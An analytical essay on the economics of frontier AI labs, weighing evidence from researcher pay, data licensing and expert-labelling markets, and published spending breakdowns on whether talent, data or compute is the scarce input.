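xAI's idle GPUs suggest that a lab can own plenty of chips and still lack people who know how to use them. If many labs were in that position, they would compete fiercely for such people, and they do. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered individual researchers up to $100 million. But a lab might pay one person that much even if it already had more researchers than it could equip.

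### Reported offers

Meta made its offers to recruit people for a new superintelligence lab. *AI人才天价薪酬背后* (宁明亮, 2026) compares three accounts of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI confirmed that Meta was bidding for people. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

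The dispute matters because a signing bonus is cash up front, while a package is usually mostly stock that a researcher earns by staying. Spread over four years, $100 million is $25 million a year. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left in September 2026, after one year. People who leave that early normally give up the stock they have not yet earned, so Meta may have paid only a fraction of the reported amount.

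Some newer figures are even less well supported. 新智元's *Anthropic开出2.7亿天价疯抢CS本科生！OpenAI迎史上最惨一周* (2026) repeats the investor Jason Calacanis's claim on a podcast that Anthropic had offered a new computer science graduate $40 million in stock over four years. Even if he was right, one offer shows little about what other graduates can expect.

Labs also pay to keep the people they have. The Verge reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was giving special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its staff. OpenAI would pay the awards over two years, and the largest came to several million dollars. The number of recipients suggests that OpenAI feared losing far more than a few top researchers.

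### Filed accounts

Documents that companies must file are better evidence. US employers hiring foreign specialists on H-1B visas have to state the salary. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires, with base salaries hitting $1.38M* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filings included two technical jobs paying $1.12 million and $1.38 million before bonuses and stock. The job title, Member of Technical Staff, is so broad that the two people could be researchers or senior managers.

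Anthropic's amended IPO filing covers all 5,300 employees, who cost just over $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in stock, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). At that rate, the average employee costs about $1.28 million a year, of which $830,000 is stock and $450,000 is salary, bonus, benefits and payroll tax. OpenAI's stock pay was higher, at about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal.

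A few enormous packages probably don't explain most of this average. If 50 people at Anthropic received $20 million a year each, they would account for $1 billion of a yearly total of about $6.8 billion, and the other 5,250 employees would still cost an average of $1.1 million each. High pay at Anthropic therefore extends well beyond the highest-paid employees, though the published totals don't separate researchers from sales staff.

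### The case that researchers are the bottleneck

*Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, a 2025 essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, argued that compute had become more abundant and that talent was "the new bottleneck in AI". A year earlier, according to the essay, everyone had been talking about the size of clusters, and the cost of training had narrowed the race to five contenders: OpenAI with Microsoft, Anthropic with Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI. New labs such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek then appeared, claiming an advantage in people rather than chips.

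Meta had huge clusters, yet it bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its new lab. Sequoia concluded that large clusters were not enough, and that labs would need exceptional people to find the new ideas required for the next advance.

The comparison with sport helps explain why pay rose so fast. As in sport, each lab has a very rich backer, and a few researchers can command extraordinary sums. But athletes often have long contracts, while an AI researcher can leave at almost any time, so a lab that wins a bidding war may face another for the same person a few months later.

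Meta is the strongest evidence for the argument. A company with many chips and disappointing models looks like the example lab past 100,000 GPUs, where spare chips sit idle unless the lab adds another researcher. The new labs are weaker evidence, because a company that can't afford a large cluster will advertise its people instead.

The compute shortage of 2026 was a rough test of whether pay had been high only because chips were plentiful. If so, the shortage should have made an additional researcher less valuable. Anthropic needed compute badly enough to buy $5 billion of it at short notice, yet in the same quarter its average employee cost more than $300,000. Sequoia may have been right about Meta in 2025, but high pay evidently doesn't require abundant chips.

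### What researchers said in 2022

Three years before Sequoia's essay, many researchers also thought they needed people more than chips. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, asked AI researchers in the United States what they would spend on first if their project's budget doubled. About 52% would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

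This question comes close to asking which input has the highest marginal product per dollar. Another question in the survey is less useful for that purpose, because an input can be essential to a project even if more of it would add nothing. That question was about respondents' most significant project, and 90% rated talent as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute.

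The survey's respondents had rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Still, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they had too little compute. A compute shortage may therefore slow research without causing many cancellations.

Gelles and colleagues looked for participants among authors in 20 leading journals and conferences and people with AI jobs on LinkedIn. They identified about 31,000 people and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, most of them in June 2022. Fewer than 2% of those identified took part, and those who did may not have been typical.

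The survey's results probably don't apply to frontier labs. Of those who completed it, 67% worked in academia and 29% in industry. A university can hire a doctoral student for far less than $1.28 million a year, so its next dollar buys much more labour than Anthropic's does. The survey also predates ChatGPT and the very large computing clusters that followed.

Even in 2022, the researchers who used the most compute were the most worried about getting enough. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that compute was holding back progress towards more general models, though they thought this affected only a small minority of researchers. That minority included the people most like today's frontier researchers.

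### What a 1% improvement is worth

Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year on research compute, and one person's ideas make that compute 1% more productive. The lab gets as much from its chips as if it had spent another $100 million, so the ideas are worth $100 million a year. For comparison, Sacra puts Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense, including for serving customers, at $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

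The value of the same 1% depends on how much compute the lab has and what it costs.

| Lab | GPUs for research | Price per GPU-hour | Compute cost per year | Value of a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 49,000 | $2.35 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Large | 486,000 | $2.35 | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Large, after prices double | 486,000 | $4.70 | $20 billion | $200 million |

The researcher is equally good in all three rows. So a lab may be willing to pay the same researcher more because it has more chips or because chips cost more, provided that the last GPU is still worth its rent. If an engineer's work had let Anthropic do without 1% of the $5 billion of short-term compute that Rijo reports, it would have saved the company $50 million in one quarter. 宁明亮 reports that Chinese recruiters justify high pay by the computing costs that a better training method saves.

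This mechanism can produce very high pay even when the lab has too many researchers. In the example lab, which has chips for only 60 of its 100 researchers, someone who made every GPU 1% more productive would let it do the work of 60.6 projects instead of 60. At $10 million a project, that is a gain of $6 million, while another ordinary researcher would add nothing. An outsider who saw the lab hire someone for $5 million might conclude that it was short of researchers, when it was short of compute.

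How much the lab pays also depends on its rivals. If the next-largest lab spends $4 billion on research compute, the same ideas are worth $40 million there. The larger lab can hire the researcher for slightly more than $40 million and keep most of the remaining $60 million of value. A jump in pay may simply mean that another rich bidder has entered the market, as Meta did in 2025.

### Superstars

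The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why slightly better performers can earn vastly more than their colleagues. His theory applies only when several mediocre performances are a poor substitute for one excellent one and a performer can reach a large audience at little extra cost. A singer, for example, can sell the same recording to millions of people, so most listeners can choose the singer they like best.

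A larger cluster makes a top AI researcher more valuable, much as a larger audience makes a top performer more valuable, because a lab can use a better training method on every chip. Suppose the best researcher would make $10 billion of annual compute 1% more productive, and the second best would make it 0.9% more productive. If the lab needs only one of them to lead its training, hiring the best is worth an extra $10 million a year. With $1 billion of annual compute, the same difference in ability would be worth $1 million a year.

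If Rosen's theory applies, stars' pay shows how much labs value a small difference in ability rather than what one more researcher of ordinary ability would add. Universities could train thousands more AI researchers without reducing the stars' pay much, unless some of the newcomers were as good as the stars.

The theory fits research less well than music. Listeners can judge a song for themselves, but a lab may not know which of 50 people was responsible for a better model, so it may pay a fortune to someone who happened to be on a successful team. Rosen's first condition may also fail if a large group of good researchers can find the same improvement as one brilliant researcher.

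### Knowledge, rivals and share prices

Labs also pay for what researchers have learned at other labs. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* describes Chinese companies competing for training "recipes", which include the size of a model, the mix of data and many small tricks. A recruiter it quotes thinks only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run. One is Zhou Chang, who moved from Alibaba to ByteDance in 2024. ByteDance reportedly paid him tens of millions of yuan a year, and he helped it make rapid progress on the models behind its video generator, Seedance.

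A researcher who brings a recipe from a competitor also knows which experiments failed, so the new employer doesn't have to repeat them. The employer is in effect buying the results of compute that the competitor already paid for, so this knowledge is worth more when compute is expensive. The industry as a whole gains less than the employer, because the knowledge already existed, though its spread may help more labs reach the frontier.

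A lab may also pay to keep someone away from a competitor. 宁明亮 argues that companies base their bids on what they would lose if a rival hired the person. Suppose a researcher adds $30 million a year to her lab's profits, and the lab would lose a further $20 million in sales if she joined a competitor. The lab should be willing to pay up to $50 million to keep her, but $20 million of that would protect its market share without speeding up AI progress.

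Rising share prices can inflate pay even if nothing about the research has changed. Suppose a lab grants a new employee $2 million in stock, which she receives in equal parts over four years, and the share price rises fivefold during the first year. The three-quarters she has yet to receive are now worth $7.5 million. A rival would have to offer about that much just to replace what she would lose by leaving. Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion by June 2026, so competitors probably faced this problem with many of its staff.

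Company accounts leave out much of this effect because they generally record stock at its value on the day of the grant. Anthropic's employees may have gained far more than the $1.1 billion in its third-quarter accounts. Their gains also depend on whether they can sell the shares. 宁明亮 points out that a private company's stock has only a paper value until an outside buyer pays for it, and that ordinary employees can end up with nothing if a larger company hires only the leaders.

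The prospect of such wealth has attracted applicants Anthropic may not want. Fortune (2026) cites a report that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. An employer that screens people this way probably has plenty of applicants, but it may still struggle to find the few it needs.

Pay also depends on how much cash employers have. The four largest cloud companies planned to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and 宁明亮 expects the premium for top researchers to shrink if these companies run short of cash or find it harder to borrow. A fall in pay could therefore reflect tighter funding rather than a greater supply of talent.

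### How to tell the explanations apart

Offers to stars can't separate these explanations, but they have different implications for everyone else.

| Explanation | Pay of ordinary researchers | Hiring | Unfilled research posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs need more researchers | Rises along with stars' pay | Grows as fast as labs can find people | Many, at all levels |
| A few people direct a lot of compute | Rises much less than stars' pay | Need not grow | Few, mostly senior |
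| Labs want rivals' knowledge, or want to keep people from rivals | Rises mainly for people from leading labs | Mostly moves people between labs | Few, for people with specific experience |
| Share prices have risen | Rises in stock, but not in salary | Need not grow | No particular pattern |

Hiring at Anthropic fits the first explanation. Its workforce grew fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. That figure includes sales and other staff, but 宁明亮 cites data from People in AI showing that its research staff grew by about 150%. The company could evidently hire many people, so even if researchers were valuable, they were not as strictly rationed as chips in the spring of 2026.

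By People in AI's count, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, a net loss of seven despite its famous pay offers. Meta may have been replacing one kind of researcher with another, or it and its rivals may have been hiring each other's researchers for what they knew. Such exchanges can raise pay without increasing the number of people doing frontier research.

People in AI also puts the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at only 0.8 years, which could reflect fast hiring rather than quick departures. If a research staff grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its members have joined within that year, so the median tenure is under a year even if nobody leaves.

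China provides the best evidence on ordinary researchers' pay. 智能涌现 quotes an employee at a large company as saying that an average researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. Pay has risen at every level, which supports the view that labs want more researchers generally. But Tencent had also begun bidding aggressively, and several startups had raised large sums, so some of the increase may reflect new money entering the market.

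High average pay at Anthropic doesn't settle the question either. Someone who costs $1.28 million a year is worth hiring if they make $10 billion of compute 0.013% more productive. Large clusters may therefore raise the pay of ordinary researchers as well as stars. About two-thirds of Anthropic's staff cost is stock, so rising share prices may also have pushed up the average.

Evidence on unfilled jobs is scarce because frontier labs seldom reveal how long their vacancies last. In the wider market, Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026) reports that Serval, an AI startup, was trying to fill 100 engineering jobs in autumn 2026. It offered recruits a $30,000 signing bonus and paid employees the same amount for a successful referral. Serval clearly found engineers hard to attract, but its bonuses were tiny compared with Meta's offers,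 and its needs may be very different from a frontier lab's.

As AI takes over coding, comparing junior and senior pay may become more informative about which skills are scarce. Claude already writes more than 90% of Anthropic's code. If labs mainly lack people who can choose good experiments, senior researchers' pay should rise relative to the pay of juniors who used to write the code. For example, a senior researcher's pay might rise from $3 million to $6 million while a junior's stayed at $600,000. If both doubled, a general shortage of researchers would be more likely, or AI might be making juniors more productive too.

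The figures so far for junior pay are hard to interpret. 智能涌现 reports that doctoral interns in core teams at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, and that two years earlier the average doctoral intern earned 10,000 yuan a month. These figures suggest a rise of more than tenfold, but they compare interns in the most sought-after teams with the average intern. A fair comparison would follow the same kinds of jobs over several years, separate salary from stock, and value each stock grant on the day the company made it.

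## What do payments for data show?

Labs also pay outside experts, including doctors, lawyers and programmers, by the hour to write and grade training material. Mercor, a company that organises such work, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. But labs take much of their training text from the web, usually without paying, so payments cover only some of the data they use. Part of the money also buys things other than training.

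### Three markets

Labs pay to license existing text, images or forum posts. They also pay people to produce new material. An expert might write a hard legal question with a model answer, or grade two answers from an AI system. In the newest market, companies sell training environments, which are programs where a model practises a task. One might imitate accounting software, contain an invented company's invoices, and check automatically whether the model has closed the books correctly. The model tries the task many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass the check.

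Unlike a GPU, an archive can serve several labs at once. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, can license the same articles to OpenAI and Meta, so more demand doesn't have to raise their price. An expert's hour is more like a GPU-hour, since a lawyer who spends it working for Anthropic can't also sell it to Google. Building an environment also takes skilled labour, but its maker can then sell copies.

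### What licences cost

Reddit, a collection of public discussion forums, was an early seller. Fortune (2024), citing Reddit's listing documents, reported that the company's January 2024 data contracts were worth $203 million over two to three years. Google reportedly pays about $60 million a year. Its deal covers more than training. Reddit said in a statement quoted by 9to5Mac that Google would get live access to new posts and new ways to display them, as well as more efficient ways to train models.

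News publishers have since signed many more licences. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) discusses the deals that Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive, has recorded. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) and *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) cover the more recent ones.

| Seller | Buyer | Year | Reported price | What the buyer gets |
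|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google | 2024 | About $60 million a year | Live posts, display and training |
| News Corp | OpenAI | 2024 | $250 million over five years | Current and archived articles |
| News Corp | Meta | 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for three years | Articles for Meta's AI products |
| Times of India's publisher | OpenAI | 2026 | About $5 million a year | News content |
| Indian Express Group | OpenAI | 2026 | About $3 million a year | News content |
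| Condé Nast | Meta | 2026 | Undisclosed | Magazine content |
| Associated Press | Anthropic | 2026 | Undisclosed | Live election polling data |

These prices give little sign that text is becoming scarcer. News Corp got about $50 million a year from OpenAI in 2024 and at most that much from Meta in 2026, though the terms probably differ. Reddit's "other revenue", which includes data licences, reached $48 million in the third quarter, up 35% from a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m*), but that could reflect more sales rather than higher prices.

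### What else a licence buys

Kelly finds that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while only 40–50% of deals today emphasize it. Including training is slightly different from emphasizing it, but the figures suggest that labs increasingly pay to use content when a model answers a question. Yelp's deal with OpenAI, for example, includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone who asks about plumbers may become a Yelp customer. Yahoo has joined a collective licence that pays publishers according to how an AI product uses their work. Checking a fact against an article may count for less than other uses, according to an explanation quoted in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. Such payments show how useful an article is to readers today, which may have little to do with its value for training.

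A licence can also end a lawsuit. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its case against OpenAI by signing an agreement, according to Tobitt. Suppose a lab values a publisher's archive at $5 million a year for training and its live articles at $20 million a year. If the lab also expects a licence to save it $25 million a year in legal costs and damages, it would pay up to $50 million a year. If a court then ruled that training was lawful and the expected saving fell to $5 million, the lab would pay no more than $30 million a year, though the articles would be just as useful.

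The publisher also has a minimum price. Supplying an archive costs almost nothing, but a publisher loses money if people read AI answers instead of visiting its site. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.4 billion at an annual rate. If Google's AI answers reduced that revenue by 1.8%, the loss would cancel out the $60 million licence.

Reddit has been trying to get better terms. Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) described early talks to replace the Google deal, and CJR reports that executives were considering a price that would rise as Reddit became more vital to AI answers. Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal* reports that by July 2026 the company might have been willing to give up the money altogether. *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated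 with Google's AI overviews* (Bell, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman, as saying "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit." If Google pays more, the increase may only compensate Reddit for lost visitors.

### The $3,000 book

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay book authors and publishers about $1.5 billion to settle their claims. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, puts the payment at roughly $3,000 per work, which implies about 500,000 works.

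The $3,000 per book settled claims over pirated copies, so it is not the price of a book for training. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy those files. A judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Anthropic could therefore buy a second-hand copy for perhaps $20, scan it and train on it.

The $3,000 mostly reflects what Anthropic stood to lose in court. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, or $75 billion for 500,000 works. Even a 2% chance of that outcome has an expected cost of $1.5 billion. The price is the same for every work, regardless of how much it improved the model.

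Anthropic's first licence with a news publisher, by contrast, bought live data. According to Ehsan, media executives said in August 2026 that the company considered its use of publishers' content fair and planned no licensing deals. But shortly before the US midterm elections in November, it signed one with the Associated Press, and Claude gave users live polling data on election night. No amount of older text could have supplied those figures. Legal risk may also have mattered, since Tobitt reports that Canadian publishers were suing Anthropic by then.

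### What experts earn

Payments for new material are better evidence about training, because a lab that hires experts to write problems has no other obvious use for those problems. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays The Information's account of Mercor's finances. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that develop AI models. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and it expected to reach an annual rate of $2.8 billion by December.

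Other suppliers are also large. Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and, before Meta's investment, expected $2 billion in 2025. Surge AI reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* estimates that labs spend about $7 billion a year in total on outside data suppliers and predicts more than $100 billion by 2030. The essay supports this prediction by calling more than tenfold growth reasonable, but tenfold growth would bring spending to only $70 billion.

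Mercor said in October 2025 that its experts earned about $85 an hour on average. Contractors receive about two-thirds of its revenue, so at that rate its revenue in the first half of 2026 paid for roughly 4.8 million hours of work, equivalent to 4,800 people working full time. Yet Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than five million experts in the company's network. Even if the average rate has changed a lot, most of them can't be getting much work. So experts in general are not scarce, though labs may still struggle to find a particular kind of surgeon or mathematician.

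Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractors' pay were the only direct cost, an expert who earned $85 an hour would have cost a lab $116 an hour at the earlier margin and $127 at the later one, and Mercor would have kept the entire 9% increase. A shortage of experts should have lowered the margin, because experts could have demanded a larger share of the revenue. But changes in the mix of products Mercor sells could also explain the increase in its margin.

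One supplier's revenue can also change for reasons unrelated to scarcity. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a security breach. Labs can also buy from Scale, Surge and Handshake AI, although the title of *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) calls Mercor an outsourcing firm that can hold OpenAI and Anthropic by the throat.

### Environments and the compute they use

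In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, whose staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications as environments where AI agents could practise. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be a large data budget, but only a fifth of what Anthropic later spent on short-term compute in a single quarter.

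The purchase price leaves out much of the cost of using an environment. Suppose a lab buys one for $50,000 and lets its model make 200,000 attempts at 50 cents each. The attempts cost $100,000, which the lab records as compute. A good environment, like a good experimental idea, makes chips more useful, so more spending on environments can increase a lab's demand for compute. If environments replace human grading for some tasks, as some researchers expect, labs will spend some of their grading money on chips instead of people.

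### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, argue that human data has become a larger cost than compute and will become the bottleneck if current trends continue. They found that the combined estimated 2024 revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, was about 3.1 times the total compute cost of training leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

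The suppliers' total revenue includes sales of data for experiments, unreleased models and customers outside the frontier labs, while the compute total includes only the final training runs of the chosen models. Zhu and Kang say in their footnotes that they exclude capital spending and the research before a final run.

Human data costs 3.1 times as much as the final runs, but including the compute that labs use for experiments can reverse this result. The table shows how the ratio changes with the amount of experiment compute.

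| Compute for experiments | Total research compute | Data cost ÷ compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 unit | 3.1 |
| 2.1 units | 3.1 units | 1.0 |
| 5 units | 6 units | 0.52 |
| 9 units | 10 units | 0.31 |

Compute costs more than data once experiments use more than 2.1 times as much compute as final runs, and they probably use far more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, mostly on work other than the final runs of released models. Scale and Surge, the largest data suppliers on Zhu and Kang's list, together took in about $2 billion from all their customers.

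Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They attribute the growth in data costs largely to Mercor, whose annualized revenue rose from $1 million to $100 million. But Mercor could have added only about $99 million to a market in which Scale alone earned $870 million, so it can't have driven the growth of the total. The 88-fold figure looks more like an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which gives a tiny company as much weight as a large one.

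Zhu and Kang's two case studies depend on assumed prices for data. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M1 model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of compute. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. At $3.57 each, the costs would be equal. They acknowledge that the $100 price applies only if a person, not a model, labels the example. In the other case, SkyRL-SQL, 600 examples would have cost an estimated $60,000, while the compute cost $360. The $360 covers only further training of an existing model and excludes the much larger cost of pretraining it.

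The calculation shows that human data is a substantial expense, but not that it is the binding input, because a lab can spend heavily on an input without being short of it. Labs also reuse good data for several models, whereas they pay for compute on every training run.

### Why a small bill can hide a shortage

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch. Even at low wages, the data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Writing ten trillion words, for example, would take ten billion hours at 1,000 words an hour and cost $50 billion at $5 an hour. Labs did not have to pay this because people had already written the text and put it online.

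Replacement cost is no better a measure of scarcity than what labs actually pay for data. Another thousand ordinary web pages might add almost nothing to a model that has already trained on billions, however long they took to write. The low price of web text also doesn't show that labs have enough of it, because web pages would still be free even when labs had used all the useful ones. Epoch AI has projected that models will have used the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

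Owners can also withdraw data that used to be free. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit would test a login-only version of its site, partly to keep AI companies from scraping its posts. If other sites do the same, labs will have less data even if licence prices don't rise.

Some data has no seller. A company's way of handling disputed invoices may exist only in its employees' heads, and its competitors may refuse to share theirs at any price a lab would pay. willdepue argues that such gaps are now the binding constraint, and that models would be as good at accounting as at programming if labs had equally thorough data for both. The comparison is suggestive, but a computer can often check whether code works, and more data might not close the gap in fields where answers are harder to verify.

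The essay also gives a reason why data might become more valuable as models improve. A system that can do 99% of a job may still need a person beside it, so the dataset that supplies the last 1% could be worth far more than earlier ones. Better algorithms could instead make data less valuable. People learn from much less data than models do, and the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that evolution doesn't account for the difference, because the human genome is far too small to store anything like a trained model. If labs found a method that efficient, the shadow price of data would fall without anyone producing more of it.

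### Using compute to make data

A lab that can't buy enough data may generate some. Suppose it needs worked solutions to a million math problems. Experts would charge $100 per solution, or $100 million. Instead, the lab has a model attempt each problem 20 times at 50 cents an attempt and keeps a correct solution wherever it finds one. This costs $10 million, which the lab records as spending on compute. If GPU rents double, the same data costs $20 million.

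Interconnects' *We aren't running out of training data* expected large companies to spend more than $10 million on inference for datasets of this kind. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* recommends that developers of open models use about 80% of their compute to select, rewrite and generate data. The post relies on estimates that this work makes training six to nine times as efficient. If so, a developer that used only 20% of its compute for training would get 1.2 to 1.8 times the benefit of using all of it to train on ordinary data.

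A shortage of data can look like a shortage of compute, because labs can use GPUs to generate the missing data, which raises demand for GPUs. This works well where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, but medical histories invented by a model don't show how real patients would have fared.

### Which price increases would show a shortage?

As with GPU-hours, price and quantity rising together for the same kind of expert would be stronger evidence of scarcity than higher spending alone, since labs may be buying more data at the same price. For example, cardiologists' rates might rise from $150 to $250 an hour while their monthly hours grow from 10,000 to 15,000. A higher average rate across all experts would be weaker evidence, because labs have moved from simple labelling towards better-paid specialist work.

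Data suppliers' margins would help show which input is scarce. If experts are scarce, their share of each payment should rise. If Mercor's margin keeps growing while experts' pay stays flat, the scarce input may instead be the ability to organise their work. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also hopes to sell to Chinese AI developers, which would add buyers to the market for the same specialists.

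The fairest comparison for licences is a training-only renewal for the same archive, with no change in legal risk. A higher price would then be hard to attribute to display rights or lawsuits. A lab might also pay extra for exclusive use, but perhaps to keep the data from rivals rather than because data is scarce. A rise in the price of environments for comparable tasks would be striking, because AI has made software much cheaper to write.

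The cost of generating a substitute limits what labs will pay for many kinds of data. If a lab can generate a checked mathematical solution for $10, it has little reason to pay an expert $100 for one. A data shortage should raise prices most for data that labs can't generate well, such as records of long medical treatments or of how a company handles unusual cases. If prices for mathematical solutions rose just as fast, more expensive compute would be a likelier cause than a data shortage.

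## How do leading labs divide their spending?

Labs pay for chips, researchers and data out of one budget. Compute takes more than half of total spending at Anthropic and at two Chinese labs that have published accounts, and staff take much less. This might reflect a shortage of chips, but a lab could also spend most of its money on chips because it has found a use for a great many of them.

### The available breakdowns

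Epoch AI divides the expenses of these three labs into compute, staff and other costs. The Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch AI relied on The Information's reports of the company's projections from December 2025, so those figures are less certain. "R&D compute" in the table covers research and final training runs.

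| Share of expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | Included with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The spending breakdowns don't list data separately. If the Chinese labs count it under other costs, it made up at most 27% of MiniMax's spending and 15% of Z.ai's. An upper limit for Anthropic's data spending is harder to estimate. The Information reported that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models, and Epoch AI treats all of that as compute, but some of it may have gone to data suppliers.

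Anthropic and MiniMax each devoted about 45% of their spending to R&D compute, but Anthropic spent more than 20 times as much on it per year. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes labs in MiniMax's position as "compute-poor".

The best breakdown for OpenAI covers only compute. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The next table compares how the four labs divided their compute spending. The estimates for final runs come from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Those for the Chinese labs cover slightly different months from the rest of the table.

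| Lab | R&D compute | Part of it for final training runs | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 7% | 26% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | No estimate | 40% |
| MiniMax, 2025 | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Z.ai, 2025 | 95% | 12% | 5% |

The OpenAI figures come from documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, before the year ended. They listed $1 billion of research compute that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. Assuming three years would raise the R&D total from $5 billion to $6 billion. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

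OpenAI's later figures are less detailed. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 total of about $17 billion, of which R&D would have taken slightly more than half, down from about three-quarters in 2024. Serving customers probably took a growing share, but the $9 billion and $17 billion figures may not use the same definitions.

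### Experiments cost more than final runs

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A shortage of R&D compute therefore mostly limits a lab's ability to try things out.

The estimates have wide margins of error. For GPT-4.5, the largest model in the OpenAI figure, Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values together give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion, though the real cost was probably well inside that range.

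Shares of spending also differ from shares of calculation, because experiments usually have a lower MFU than final runs. If final runs achieved 40% MFU and everything else achieved 20%, OpenAI's final runs would account for 9.6% of its R&D compute spending but 17.5% of the useful calculations.

Denain and Wu considered whether labs behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share doesn't fit, MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, and three labs are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, a lab that copies its rivals can make progress with much less research compute than they needed.

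### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

Rijo reports the revenue and operating results from Anthropic's amended IPO filing of 2 November, which gives third-quarter results. The first-quarter figures below are the first-half total minus the second quarter, and operating expenses are revenue minus the operating result.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
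| First | $4.7 billion | $6.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |

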